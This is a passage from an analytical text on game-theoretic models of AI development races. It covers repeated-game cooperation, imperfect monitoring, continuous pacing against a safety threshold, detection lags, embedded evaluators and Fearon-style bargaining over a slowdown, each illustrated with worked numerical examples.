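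Oye offers a simpler answer to backward induction, that governments seldom know when the last round will be. This is a good answer for trade disputes or military budgets, but it is less reassuring for AI, because many developers expect a particular event to end the race and may be able to tell when it is approaching.

### When AGI ends the game

Developers can still cooperate without knowing when the race will end, because that uncertainty only lowers the discount factor. But if the race ends with AGI, the final round also decides who gets the prize, and a developer may win it by racing in that round. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a repeated version to their one-shot model.

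In each round, two countries choose whether to hold back or race. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in that round, and each country collects an interim return from ordinary progress in AI. The return is C for each if both held back and D for each if both raced. If only one raced, it gets F and the other gets E. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, and play stops. As before, R is the payoff from mutual restraint, c the shared cost of a race and g the expected gain from racing. The model has no separate discount factor, so later rounds count for less only because they may never happen.

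The expected number of rounds that pass without AGI is p ÷ (1 − p). Permanent restraint is therefore worth R + [p ÷ (1 − p)]C to each country, and permanent mutual racing is worth R − c + [p ÷ (1 − p)]D.

Now suppose both use grim trigger and one country breaks the agreement. If AGI arrives in that very round, the country gets R + g − c. If not, it gets F for the round and then the value of permanent mutual racing. Its expected payoff is

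(1 − p)(R + g − c) + p(F + R − c + [p ÷ (1 − p)]D).

Comparing this with the value of permanent restraint and rearranging, restraint holds if

c + [p ÷ (1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)g + p(F − D).

The left-hand side is what a country loses by starting a race, since it bears the shared cost and forgoes the better returns from a calm interim. The right-hand side is what it gains from one round's head start, either because AGI arrives before its rival can respond or because racing alone gives a higher payoff in that round. When p is close to zero, the condition reduces to c > g, the condition for mutual restraint in the one-shot game.

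With the earlier values of g = 2 and c = 1, the one-shot game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Let C be 1, D be 0.8 and F be 1.3, which are also invented numbers. If p is 0.9, the left-hand side is 2.8 and the right-hand side is 0.65, so restraint holds easily. If p is 0.2, the two sides are 1.05 and 1.7, so restraint fails. The threshold is a p of about 0.52, at which the countries expect AGI in about the second round.

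A round here is the time a country needs to notice that its rival is racing and to respond. Restraint therefore depends on the chance that AGI arrives within that time, and faster detection can make up for a nearer AGI. Other changes to the example matter more:

| Change to the example | Restraint holds if p is above | Expected rounds until AGI at that p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 2 |
| Mutual restraint brings no better interim return than mutual racing (C = D = 0.8) | 0.67 | 3 |
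| The first country to AGI gets 50 instead of 10 (g = 12) | 0.85 | 7 |
| Mutual racing brings the better interim return (C = 0.8, D = 1) | Never | – |
| The cost of a race is 3 instead of 1 | Always | – |

The size of the prize matters especially to anyone who expects AGI to be worth far more than today's AI. In the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, for instance, the final prize is 25 times the amount at stake in each round. With a prize that large, even a small chance of winning immediately carries a lot of weight.

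The fourth row shows how much depends on C being larger than D. Abraham and colleagues conclude that stable cooperation is possible for a large enough p if C is larger than D, but they assume this condition holds in the AI industry and do not estimate either quantity. Mutual racing could lower returns if developers bid up chip prices and researchers' salaries, or if hasty releases cause accidents. It could also raise returns by getting better models to customers sooner. If racing raises returns, developers give up more by holding back when the wait for AGI is longer, and the usual advice to lengthen the race is wrong.

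Oddly for a model of a race, the model also gives AGI the same chance of arriving in each round however fast the countries go. If speed does affect that chance and all the interim returns are zero, a country that breaks the agreement gets 7 if AGI arrives in that round and 5 otherwise, compared with 6 from restraint. It should race if racing makes AGI more likely than not to arrive before its rival responds. The agreement could therefore fail even if AGI looks ten rounds away while both countries hold back, because a country that sprinted could have a 60 per cent chance of reaching it in one round. Large interim returns would discourage sprinting, since bringing AGI forward also cuts those returns short.

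Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that p may change over time as knowledge accumulates. If p falls, backward induction can apply again even though nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Suppose both countries know that from 2030 AGI will be too close for restraint to hold. Both will then race from 2030 whatever happens earlier, so in 2029 neither has any future cooperation to lose, and both race that year too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. The argument is weaker if the countries are unsure of the date. The chance that the final phase begins next round then has the same effect as any other chance that the game will end, and restraint can last while that chance is small.

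All this assumes that AGI would end the game. *Against racing to AGI* (by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it could not, the losers could still retaliate, and a developer would have to consider how its rivals would treat it afterwards. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the next round, but would have only a 20 per cent chance of putting its owner beyond retaliation, the chance that the rivalry ends next round is 10 per cent. Much of the disagreement about whether reciprocity can restrain AI developers may stem from different estimates of that second probability, about which nobody has much evidence.

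### What developers can see of each other

Repetition cannot help developers who never learn what their rivals did, but real monitoring would probably give them some imperfect information. An inspectorate might raise a public alarm with probability y if one developer races and with probability z if neither does, with both developers racing forever after the first alarm. False alarms would also end cooperation, so the possibility of them reduces the future value that a developer would risk by racing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7, 6, 5 and 3, restraint holds if the discount factor is at least 1 ÷ (1 + y − 2z).

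With perfect monitoring, the threshold is still 1/2. If the inspectorate catches 80 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet rounds, the threshold rises to 0.63. If it catches only half of violations, with the same rate of false alarms, the threshold is 0.77. If the alarm is no more than twice as likely when somebody races as when nobody does, no amount of patience is enough.

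Mistaken punishment lowers payoffs even when the threat deters cheating. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the 80 per cent inspectorate, grim trigger gives each developer a discounted average of 5.53 per round, only about half of the possible improvement from 5 to 6. This is because a false alarm sooner or later sets off a permanent race between two developers that had kept their word. If they race for just two rounds after each alarm, the average rises to 5.85 and neither developer gains by cheating.

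Tit-for-tat works badly when each developer relies on its own intelligence about the other. One mistaken report starts the cycle of alternating retaliation, and another can turn the cycle into continuous mutual racing. If mistakes in both directions are equally common, the pair eventually spend only a quarter of their rounds in mutual restraint, however rare the mistakes are, and their average payoff is 5.25. A developer can do better by ignoring some apparent offences. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can randomly ignore up to 44 per cent of them before its rival would do better by always racing.

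Developers may also disagree about what counts as racing. Oye notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had very different ideas of what would violate détente, so each could accuse the other of breaking the agreement while the other believed it was keeping it. Developers might similarly disagree about whether one of them is racing if it trains a larger model while doubling its safety staff. Agreeing on even a rough measure, such as the computing power used for training, would help.

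The measure also has to cover the behaviour that matters. In 2026, AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast companies develop. In a repeated game, cooperation could survive without formal penalties, because competitors could retaliate themselves. But a company that speeds up does not break the accord, so its competitors have no agreed grounds for retaliating.

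### More than two developers

Oye argues that cooperation becomes harder as the number of players grows. One reason is that a single impatient developer can break an agreement. If each developer has a 90 per cent chance of being patient enough for grim trigger, the chance that all of them are patient enough is 81 per cent with two developers, 59 per cent with five and 35 per cent with ten. False alarms also become more common. If each developer wrongly appears to have raced in 2 per cent of rounds, at least one false alarm occurs in 4 per cent of rounds with two developers and in 18 per cent with ten.

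Punishment also becomes less precise. With two developers, racing in reply to a violation harms the violator, but when four of five developers race in reply, they also harm each other. Fudenberg and Maskin give an extreme example in which three players always receive identical payoffs, so none can punish another without suffering just as much. The folk theorem fails in that game, because players cannot push each other's average payoff below what they would get in one particular equilibrium of the one-shot game. The theorem holds if players' payoffs can differ enough for the group to reward those who carry out a punishment.

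The danger from a reckless AI race is close to the extreme example, because a catastrophe would probably harm everyone. Profits and military advantages are not shared this way. To discipline one member, a group would therefore do better to withhold something from it, such as chips, customers or access to shared research, than to start racing too.

Adding competitors can raise the danger even if each company becomes more careful. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, companies divide their computing power between capability research and serving customers. As more companies join, each may devote a smaller share to research, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calibrates. The paper's unusual remedy is for every company to publish its capability findings at once. All would then work from the same frontier, and each would slow to the pace they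 would have chosen together. Few companies would volunteer for this, and publishing the findings would also give them to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

### Advice for a race that repeats

A developer that wants restraint in a repeated race should hold back first, respond visibly when a rival races, and make it easy for the rival to return to the agreement. It must also be able to carry out its response. Oye observes that governments often find it easier to win support at home for one fixed policy than for a policy that changes with the rival's behaviour. Arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even in return for a concession by the other side. An AI company that had promised investors a new model might have similar trouble slowing down again after a rival did, so it would help to settle the terms for slowing down before anyone speeds up.

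Monitoring deserves investment because better detection deters violations and fewer false alarms reduce the harm from mistaken punishments. Developers who cannot monitor each other reliably should choose short punishments, because they will sometimes punish a developer that complied.

Cooperation is also easier when no single round is decisive. Oye contrasts military budgets, which resemble a repeated game because next year's choices will be much like this year's, with a surprise attack, which changes everything that follows. AI developers could make their competition more like military budgeting by agreeing to advance in small steps, with an inspection before each one. Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Robert Axelrod recommended dividing large exchanges into small steps, so that cheating at any one step gains little and puts all the later steps at risk.

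Reciprocity is weakest when AGI is close, so countries that wait for clear signs of danger may wait too long for retaliation to work. If they start early, they can use the years when retaliation still works to set up controls that do not depend on it, such as joint custody of the largest data centres or limits built into the chips.

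## Races in which developers adjust their speed continuously

A developer that discovers a rival's sprint can move staff and computing power within weeks, without waiting for a new round. The sooner it responds, the less the rival gains from sprinting. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 7, 6, 5 and 3 are amounts earned per year. Compared with mutual restraint, a developer that races alone gains 1 a year until its rival responds, after which both lose 1 a year. If the response takes six months, the first racer gains 0.5 before it comes. If the response takes a week, the gain is about 0.02, and one week of mutual racing cancels it.

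### A Prisoner's Dilemma played in real time

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested this with students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. (This is Daniel Friedman, not the Friedman of the 1971 theorem.) Anonymous pairs played for 60 seconds at a time. In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, and each saw the other's switches almost at once. In another version, the minute had eight subperiods, and players saw each other's choice only at the end of each one. A third version was one-shot. Mutual cooperation for a whole minute earned each player 10 points, and cooperating against a defector earned nothing. The other two payoffs varied:

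| Defecting alone | Mutual defection | Median cooperation, continuous | Eight subperiods | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |

In the continuous version, the median player responded to a defection in 0.62 seconds. With the payoffs in the last row, a player who defected halfway through the minute would therefore gain about 0.08 points before the other player responded and lose nearly 1 point afterwards. With eight subperiods, the other player could not respond for 7.5 seconds, so the defector would gain 1 point in that time and lose only 0.75 afterwards.

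The median pair cooperated until the last few seconds, even though everyone knew when the minute would end and backward induction therefore predicts defection throughout. Players who defected earlier went back to cooperating in 82 per cent of cases. Friedman and Oprea explain this by how little a player can lose by waiting for the other to defect, so people may not bother to pre-empt each other. In the continuous version with the hardest payoffs, a player who waits earns at most 0.16 points less than the best possible reply would, compared with up to 2 points less with eight subperiods.

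Further sessions divided the minute into 2 to 60 subperiods. With 2 or 4 subperiods, cooperation never got started, and with 60 it came close to the continuous level. In between, cooperation fell almost linearly as the delay grew, by roughly 42 percentage points for each tenth of the minute players had to wait.

The effect of a delay therefore depends on its share of the whole contest. A company that needs six months to notice a sprint in a five-year race faces a delay of 10 per cent, only slightly better than in a contest divided into eight subperiods. Nobody has shown that the relationship between delay and cooperation is the same for companies as for students playing for about $17.50, but fast responses seem to help firms cooperate outside the laboratory. Friedman and Oprea cite a computerised system that let American airlines monitor and match each other's fares in the early 1990s. According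 to the US Department of Justice, it helped them keep prices high.

Another important difference between the laboratory game and an AI race is that a developer that sprints for six months keeps the lead it has built. In the game, a student who had been exploited for half a second was at no disadvantage afterwards.

### A race against a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that can change speed at any moment, combining quick responses with lasting leads. Full speed is 1. The safety threshold, which represents alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a rate g between 0 and 1. The frontier is the leading company's capability.

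Once the frontier passes the threshold, a disaster that ends both companies' profits occurs at a hazard rate λ, which can grow with the distance past the threshold. If λ stays at 0.7, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50 per cent.

A company with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, with α greater than β. If both companies advance together at full speed, profits grow at rate α − β. Companies discount future profits at rate r.

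Fudenberg and Koh look mainly for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each company bases its speed only on the two companies' capabilities and the safety threshold, and its plan is optimal whatever those three values are. A company therefore cannot punish a rival for past behavior that did not change any of these values. It can respond to a surprise sprint, because the sprint puts one company ahead.

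They compare two sets of strategies. Under the racing profile, both companies always go at full speed. Under the pacing profile, a company's speed depends on its position:

- Two level companies race while they are below the safety threshold and advance at speed g once they reach it. If they find themselves a little above it, they pause until it catches up, and if they are far above it, they race.
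- A company that is behind races until it draws level.
- A company that is ahead decides whether and when to slow down and let the other catch up.

### Three regions of danger

This example uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, with a hazard λ that is the same at any distance above the threshold. Payoffs are multiples of a company's current rate of profit. If two companies both start at the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)) = 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.40 to each, and racing forever is worth 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 ÷ (2 + λ).

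| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Chance of disaster within one time unit if both race | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.435 | 26% | Racing |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.370 | 50% | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.3125 | 70% | Pacing |

The boundaries between the regions are (1 − g)(α − β), here 0.5, and (1 − g)α, here 1. They come from comparing the hazard λ with the profit growth a company gives up by slowing down. A company that slows from 1 to g loses (1 − g)α in growth from its own progress. If its rival slows down too, it recovers (1 − g)β because the rival takes less of its business. A joint slowdown that removes the hazard is therefore worthwhile when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). If the rival will not slow down, the company recovers nothing, so slowing down is worthwhile only when λ is above (1 − g)α.

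At a hazard of 0.3, which means a 26 per cent chance of disaster in each unit of time, either company can secure a payoff of at least 0.435 by racing, whatever its rival does. There is therefore no Markov perfect equilibrium in which both companies start level and pace for ever. They race because they prefer to, despite the risk.

At a hazard of 0.7, both companies would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. If one of two level companies drops to speed g while the other keeps racing, the racing company becomes the frontier and the hazard stays at 0.7. The slower company faces the same danger with a shrinking share of the business, and its payoff falls from 0.370 to 0.27. If both expect pacing, a company that speeds up brings back the danger and its rival speeds up at once, so the company that sped up first gets 0.370 instead of 0.40. The choice resembles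 a Stag Hunt, and the model does not determine which equilibrium the companies will reach.

At 1.2, the threat to race regardless is no longer credible. A company that is slightly ahead and exactly at the capability threshold does better by holding the frontier there for a while, even if its rival never slows down, because each moment of safety is worth more than the lead the company loses in that time.

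When the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ in these comparisons with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. They find that faster safety progress favours pacing. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.7 would rule out the racing profile.

Making advanced systems less dangerous can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose research cuts the hazard above the threshold from 1.2 to 0.3. Two companies that had been pacing with no risk would start racing, with a 26 per cent chance of disaster in the first unit of time. In this model, funding research that lets companies build more capability safely is therefore a better bet than funding research that only makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold.

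### Why a leader may wait for its rival

Under the pacing profile, the leader may slow down to let the follower catch up, whereas in most races it tries to stay ahead. The follower's progress adds no danger while the follower is behind the frontier, and both will pace once they are level.

A large lead can prevent a slowdown that two close rivals could manage. Suppose the hazard is 0.7 and the leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.05. If the leader moves at speed g while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.1 time units. Waiting in this way and then pacing for ever is worth 0.383 to the leader, while racing is worth 0.370, so the leader waits. With a lead of 0.2, catching up would take 0.4 time units and waiting would be worth only 0.353, so the leader would race. The leader switches from waiting to racing at a lead of just under 0.10.

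Whether the leader should wait also depends on what it expects to happen next. If it waits out a lead of 0.05 and the rival then keeps racing, its payoff is 0.361, less than if it had never waited.

The same is true of the distance above the safety threshold. Two level companies that are already above it must pause while safety catches up, and during the pause they forgo growth but remain in danger. At a hazard of 0.7, they prefer to pause only if they are less than about 0.035 above the threshold, a distance they could cover by racing for 0.07 time units. Beyond that, they race forever. The constant hazard exaggerates how quickly this happens, because moving further above the threshold does not increase the danger. If the hazard rises with distance, pausing remains worthwhile much further above the threshold. A leader just above the threshold can even do better by racing a little longer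 before it pauses.

### What a memory adds

The companies might also base their choices on past moves, as in grim trigger. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing to both companies at every later point. With the profit formula above, this is the same condition as before. Basing choices on past moves therefore doesn't make permanent pacing sustainable at a hazard of 0.3, and it isn't needed at 0.7.

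Memory does allow more elaborate bargains, some of them dangerous. If the hazard is constant and lies between the cutoffs, and r + λ is less than α, there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives both companies more than pacing does. They take turns to develop, each accepting a period above the safety threshold while the other profits. Values of α = 2, β = 1.5, r = 1, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.5 meet the conditions. Companies may therefore cooperate to share the profits of a risky race, so a government cannot take an agreement between them as proof of safety.

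Developers who start level on the threshold race in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if the risk is low and they discount the future heavily. In the example with a hazard of 0.3, which assumes a discount rate of 3, the rate would have to be above 4.7 for this to happen.

### How long a sprint can stay hidden

In the model so far, each company sees its rival's capability at every moment. When Fudenberg and Koh add a detection lag, L, a company's internal progress stays hidden and brings neither profits nor danger until the company deploys it.

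A company that secretly races has a lead of (1 − g)L by the time its rival finds out. The rival then races as well, but it moves at the same speed and never closes the gap. Measured from the date when the first hidden progress reaches the market, the value of cheating at a hazard of 0.7 is

B(L) = 0.4545 − 0.0842 × e^(−2.2L).

With no lag, this is 0.370, the value of an ordinary race. It passes 0.40, the value of pacing, when L is about 0.20. By then the cheater has a lead of 0.10, which makes its profits about 10 per cent higher than in a level race for as long as it survives. Above that lag, pacing collapses. The limit depends heavily on the danger:

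| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

A time unit has no fixed length, so policymakers cannot use 0.20 directly as a target. If a unit is ten years, the example has a discount rate of 30 per cent a year, a hazard of 7 per cent a year and a longest tolerable lag of about two years. If a unit is one year, the discount rate is 300 per cent, the hazard is 70 per cent and the lag is about ten weeks. Companies need to learn of a sprint sooner when profits grow faster with capability.

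Faster detection makes pacing possible, but companies may still race. With any positive detection lag, mutual racing remains a Nash equilibrium however high the hazard is, and even perfect monitoring leaves a coordination problem at 0.7.

### The case for embedded evaluators

A company can shorten the lag by committing to reveal its internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using a third-party "embedded evaluator", such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models. In the example with a hazard of 0.7, pacing is impossible at a lag of 0.3, but an evaluator that cut the lag to 0.1 would make it possible.

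This works only if the rival hears about the sprint. An evaluator who reports privately to the company's own board, or who sees finished models but not the training runs under way, leaves the lag between competitors unchanged. The companies must also be able to act on the news, which may take months if their plans for computing power are fixed.

In the one-shot models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, learning how capable rivals are can make a race more dangerous. An evaluator embedded in a company would mainly inform rivals about the company's behaviour, while they still have time to respond. But evidence of a sprint is usually also evidence of capability, and near the finishing line it could make rivals rush, as in the one-shot models. The evaluator could reduce that risk by reporting only whether the company has exceeded an agreed pace, which would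 do little to help rivals judge their chances of winning or copy the company's work.

### When a company cannot restart

Fudenberg and Koh published *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models a harsher version of the race, two months before their paper on pacing. In this model, each company advances at full speed until it stops, and it can never restart. The danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it, as if disaster would strike at some unknown level of capability. Once both companies stop, the danger ends and their profits continue.

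If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a ceiling. This is the point where a company would stop even if its rival had stopped there too, because the proportional gain in profits from going further no longer exceeds the hazard. A company that stops at the ceiling knows that the other will also stop. There is also a floor, the point where a company would stop if its rival had never started.

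In one of the paper's examples, a company's profit depends on its own technology and its market share. When rivals split the market equally whatever they do, the ceiling and floor are both at a capability of 1.0. When market share depends on who is ahead (with a sensitivity of 1 on the paper's scale), the ceiling rises to 3.5 and the floor to 1.9. Competition for customers can therefore lead companies to develop the technology to a much more dangerous level, even with perfect information.

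If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, the companies may never stop. In one example, racing forever is worth 1.18 times current profits to each company, stopping together is worth 10 times current profits, and disaster would strike after one time unit on average. If the average delay exceeds 15 time units, racing forever is an equilibrium, because if one company stopped, disaster would probably strike before its rival did the same. If the average delay is shorter, the companies eventually stop in every equilibrium, although each would prefer to stop second.

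Faster news can still do harm when companies doubt each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival may be "crazy" and never stop. In the same example, if each company puts the chance that its rival is rational at only 8 per cent, two rational companies can agree to stop simultaneously when the average delay in news is above about 2.3 time units, because waiting for proof would take too long. With a shorter delay, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmation, and the agreement fails. Stopping first and counting on the other to follow is worthwhile only when the average delay drops below about 0.56, so every equilibrium between those two figures ends in disaster.

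Weak monitoring could therefore be worse than none, but this result assumes that a company that stops development can't restart it. A company that can restart risks only the time it spends paused, so it has less reason to insist on proof before it slows down. Reversible pauses, with quick reports of whether the other company has paused, seem a better first step than a permanent moratorium.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. The models predict such answers from companies in the middle region, where each would slow down only if the others did too. But the answers are weak evidence that the companies are in that region, because an executive who preferred racing would have much the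 same reason to say yes.

### Races in which waiting brings knowledge

A developer that waits may also learn how to make its own system safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states seeking a decisive military or political advantage from a new technology. The race proceeds in rounds, but like the continuous models it includes a variable that changes during the race, in this case how much each side knows.

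Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every round it either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more advanced than its knowledge allows. Deploying the most advanced version available is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster, than deploying the version one level below. A state that waits may move up a level, and at level 3 it can deploy without risk. The winner's payoff is 0 and the loser's is −e, where e is the enmity between the states. A disaster gives both states −1, which is always worse than losing. Stafford and colleagues study Markov perfect equilibria in which both states follow the same strategy, and they choose the safest when there are several.

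In this model, a safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In one example, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. If deploying the most advanced version carries a 21 per cent risk, both states wait, and the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4 per cent. If engineers reduce that risk to 16 per cent, both deploy as fast as they can, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17 per cent. Further safety improvements lower the chance of disaster, because the states are already deploying as fast as they can. Large improvements in safety may therefore be worth sharing with a rival when small ones are not. When enmity is higher, states are more likely to deploy the riskiest version anyway, so making it safer is more likely to help.

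A close race can also be safer than an unequal one. If enmity is high and the laggard's less advanced technology has a fair chance of working, the laggard gambles by deploying it, and the leader may deploy early to win before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. But if enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance, it waits, and catching up makes the race riskier. Stafford and colleagues get similar results with more than two states, where having two leaders and one laggard can be safest.

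This is a second reason for a leader to let a rival catch up, besides the joint pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. It applies only to certain rivals, and a government would need to know how desperate and capable the rival is before acting on it. The draft suggests that reducing enmity may be a better policy than adjusting the gap, because lower enmity never increases the danger in the model.

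### How much depends on the assumptions

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two companies. Suppose a third joins the worked example and takes as much business from each rival as the second does. If all three raced, their profits would not grow (2 − 1 − 1 = 0), so all three would prefer joint pacing at any positive hazard. But any one of them could still push the frontier above safety, and the paper does not show that three companies could sustain the agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, the ceiling also applies to more than two companies if each sees immediately when another stops. If that news is delayed, a company would have to guess about several rivals instead of one.

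In the pacing model, safety progress comes from outside the companies, at a rate they cannot change. In reality, their own researchers produce some of it, and some of that work may need the most capable models. If slowing down cut the growth of safety from 0.5 to 0.3, pacing at the new rate would be worth 0.370, the same as racing at a hazard of 0.7. If a slowdown instead freed people and computing power for safety work, pacing would be worth more than 0.40. The companies must also agree on where the threshold is, which is harder than observing a rival's speed.

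Of the model's assumptions, the lack of a final prize probably favours pacing the most. At a hazard of 0.7, a company whose sprint is seen immediately loses only 0.03 in value by starting a race. A 1 per cent better chance of a prize worth three time units of current profits would outweigh that loss. Companies that expect AGI to bring the winner vastly more than their present business would hold back only if the hazard were far higher or if there were controls that did not depend on self-interest.

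However, a company in the model loses only its future profits in a disaster. Suppose its owners also assign a monetary value to the harm to themselves and everyone else, and that this value grows in proportion to profits. At a hazard of 0.3, where profit alone favours racing, joint pacing becomes the better outcome once this extra loss is worth a little over a quarter of a time unit's profits, which is very little for a catastrophe. Even then, racing and pacing would both be equilibria, so each company would still need a reason to expect the other to slow down.

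## Bargaining over a slowdown while development continues

Two developers that both want a slowdown still have to agree on its terms. If each halves the computing power it uses for training, the larger one keeps its advantage, whereas a common ceiling on training runs would remove it. They must also agree on how long the slowdown lasts and who checks that it is happening. Most of the models so far have a single outcome called mutual restraint, so there are no terms to negotiate. Real developers would probably keep developing while they negotiated.

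### Fearon's two-stage model

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation between states allows many possible agreements, which the states rank differently. They therefore have to bargain over which agreement to adopt before they can enforce it. The bargaining resembles Chicken, because each side wants the other to concede but would rather concede than never agree. The enforcement resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side is tempted to break the agreement. Fearon concludes that political scientists, who often ask whether a dispute is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Chicken or a Stag Hunt, are usually asking the wrong question.

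In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals, each favouring a different state. Under either deal, their benefits add up to 1 a year. Until one state accepts the deal it likes less, both lose *c* each year. This is a war of attrition, a contest in which each side decides how long to hold out and the first to give up loses. Once the states agree, a state that breaks the deal gets a benefit of *a* per year until its rival responds after a detection lag Δ. Both then race for ever and again lose *c* each year. Both discount the future at a rate *r*, and a lower *r* means they are more patient.

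Suppose, with invented numbers, that one deal gives the United States a payoff of 0.6 a year and China 0.4, and that the other reverses the shares. Racing gives each state −0.5 a year (c = 0.5), and breaking the deal gives a state 5 a year (a = 5) until its rival responds, after a lag of Δ years. At a discount rate of r, a state with a share of z keeps the deal if rΔ is at most ln((a + c) ÷ (a − z)). For a share of 0.4 that limit is about 0.18, so at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year either deal holds if the lag is no longer than about 1.8 years. An even split would hold for a lag of up to about 2 years, but a state with a share of only 0.1 would break the deal if the lag were longer than about 1.2 years.

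In the bargaining stage, a state that waits another year instead of conceding loses 0.9, which is the 0.4 it would have received plus its cost of 0.5. If its rival concedes first, it gains an extra 0.2 a year for ever, worth 0.2 ÷ r, where r is the discount rate. In the mixed equilibrium, each state concedes at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the gain is worth 2, so each state concedes at a rate of 0.45 a year (0.9 ÷ 2), and they agree after 1.1 years on average. Fearon's general formula for the average delay is (x − y) ÷ (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)]), where x and y are a state's shares under the better and the worse deal and c1 and c2 are the two states' costs.

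| Discount rate per year | Longest detection lag the deal survives | Average delay before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 10% | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 11 months | 7 months |
| 40% | 5 months | 3 months |

Patience makes a deal easier to keep but slower to reach. A patient state counts the benefits of better terms further into the future, so those terms are worth more to it, while a year of waiting still lowers its payoff by 0.9. It therefore has more reason to hold out. Patience supports restraint in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and can prolong a fight in repeated Chicken. Fearon's model contains both effects, at different stages of the same negotiation.

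A long standoff is possible but not inevitable, since in other equilibria one state gives in immediately. Fearon gives a numerical example in which the better deal is 20 per cent better than the worse one and the discount rate is 10 per cent. Even in the slowest equilibrium of that example, the states agree within a year 63 per cent of the time.

The result also depends on there being only two deals. If states can propose any compromise and know each other's costs, bargaining theory generally predicts that they will agree at once, however patient they are. A slowdown is easy to divide, since the parties can vary it by the week or by the chip. But Fearon notes that delay can return when each side is unsure how much the other would lose without a deal. Suppose the winner takes the whole benefit, and each state knows its own yearly cost of racing but only that its rival's is somewhere between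 1 and 2. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a state with a cost of 1.5 holds out for up to four years and one with a cost of 1.2 for up to eleven, because holding out proves that racing costs it little. The average delay is about 0.3 ÷ r, or three years. (Fearon gives about 1 ÷ r, but that is the average time at which the more stubborn state would have given up.)

Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had read the same period as Deadlock, meaning that American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could get. One rivalry does not provide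 enough evidence to determine which reading is right.

The same history suggests that serious bargaining begins once an agreement can be verified. While the Soviet Union refused inspections and nobody could verify an agreement by other means, neither it nor the United States had much reason to negotiate seriously. Once satellites could count missiles, the main obstacles to the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement were disagreements over which missiles to include and at what levels. Better monitoring of AI development might likewise shift the argument from whether a slowdown is enforceable to who should slow down most.

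### When waiting is dangerous

Holding out in Fearon's model costs money and delays a deal, but it never ends in catastrophe. Suppose instead that while the two states hold out, there is a rate h per year of a disaster that would end all benefits for both, and that a deal removes this danger. A state that waits then also risks losing the deal it could have had. In the example, each state therefore concedes at a rate of 4.5r + 2h instead of 4.5r, and the chance that disaster comes before agreement is h ÷ (5h + 9r).

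| Yearly rate of disaster | Discount rate | Average length of standoff | Chance that it ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 13 months | 0% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 10 months | 4% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 6 months | 11% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 17 months | 7% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 8 months | 14% |

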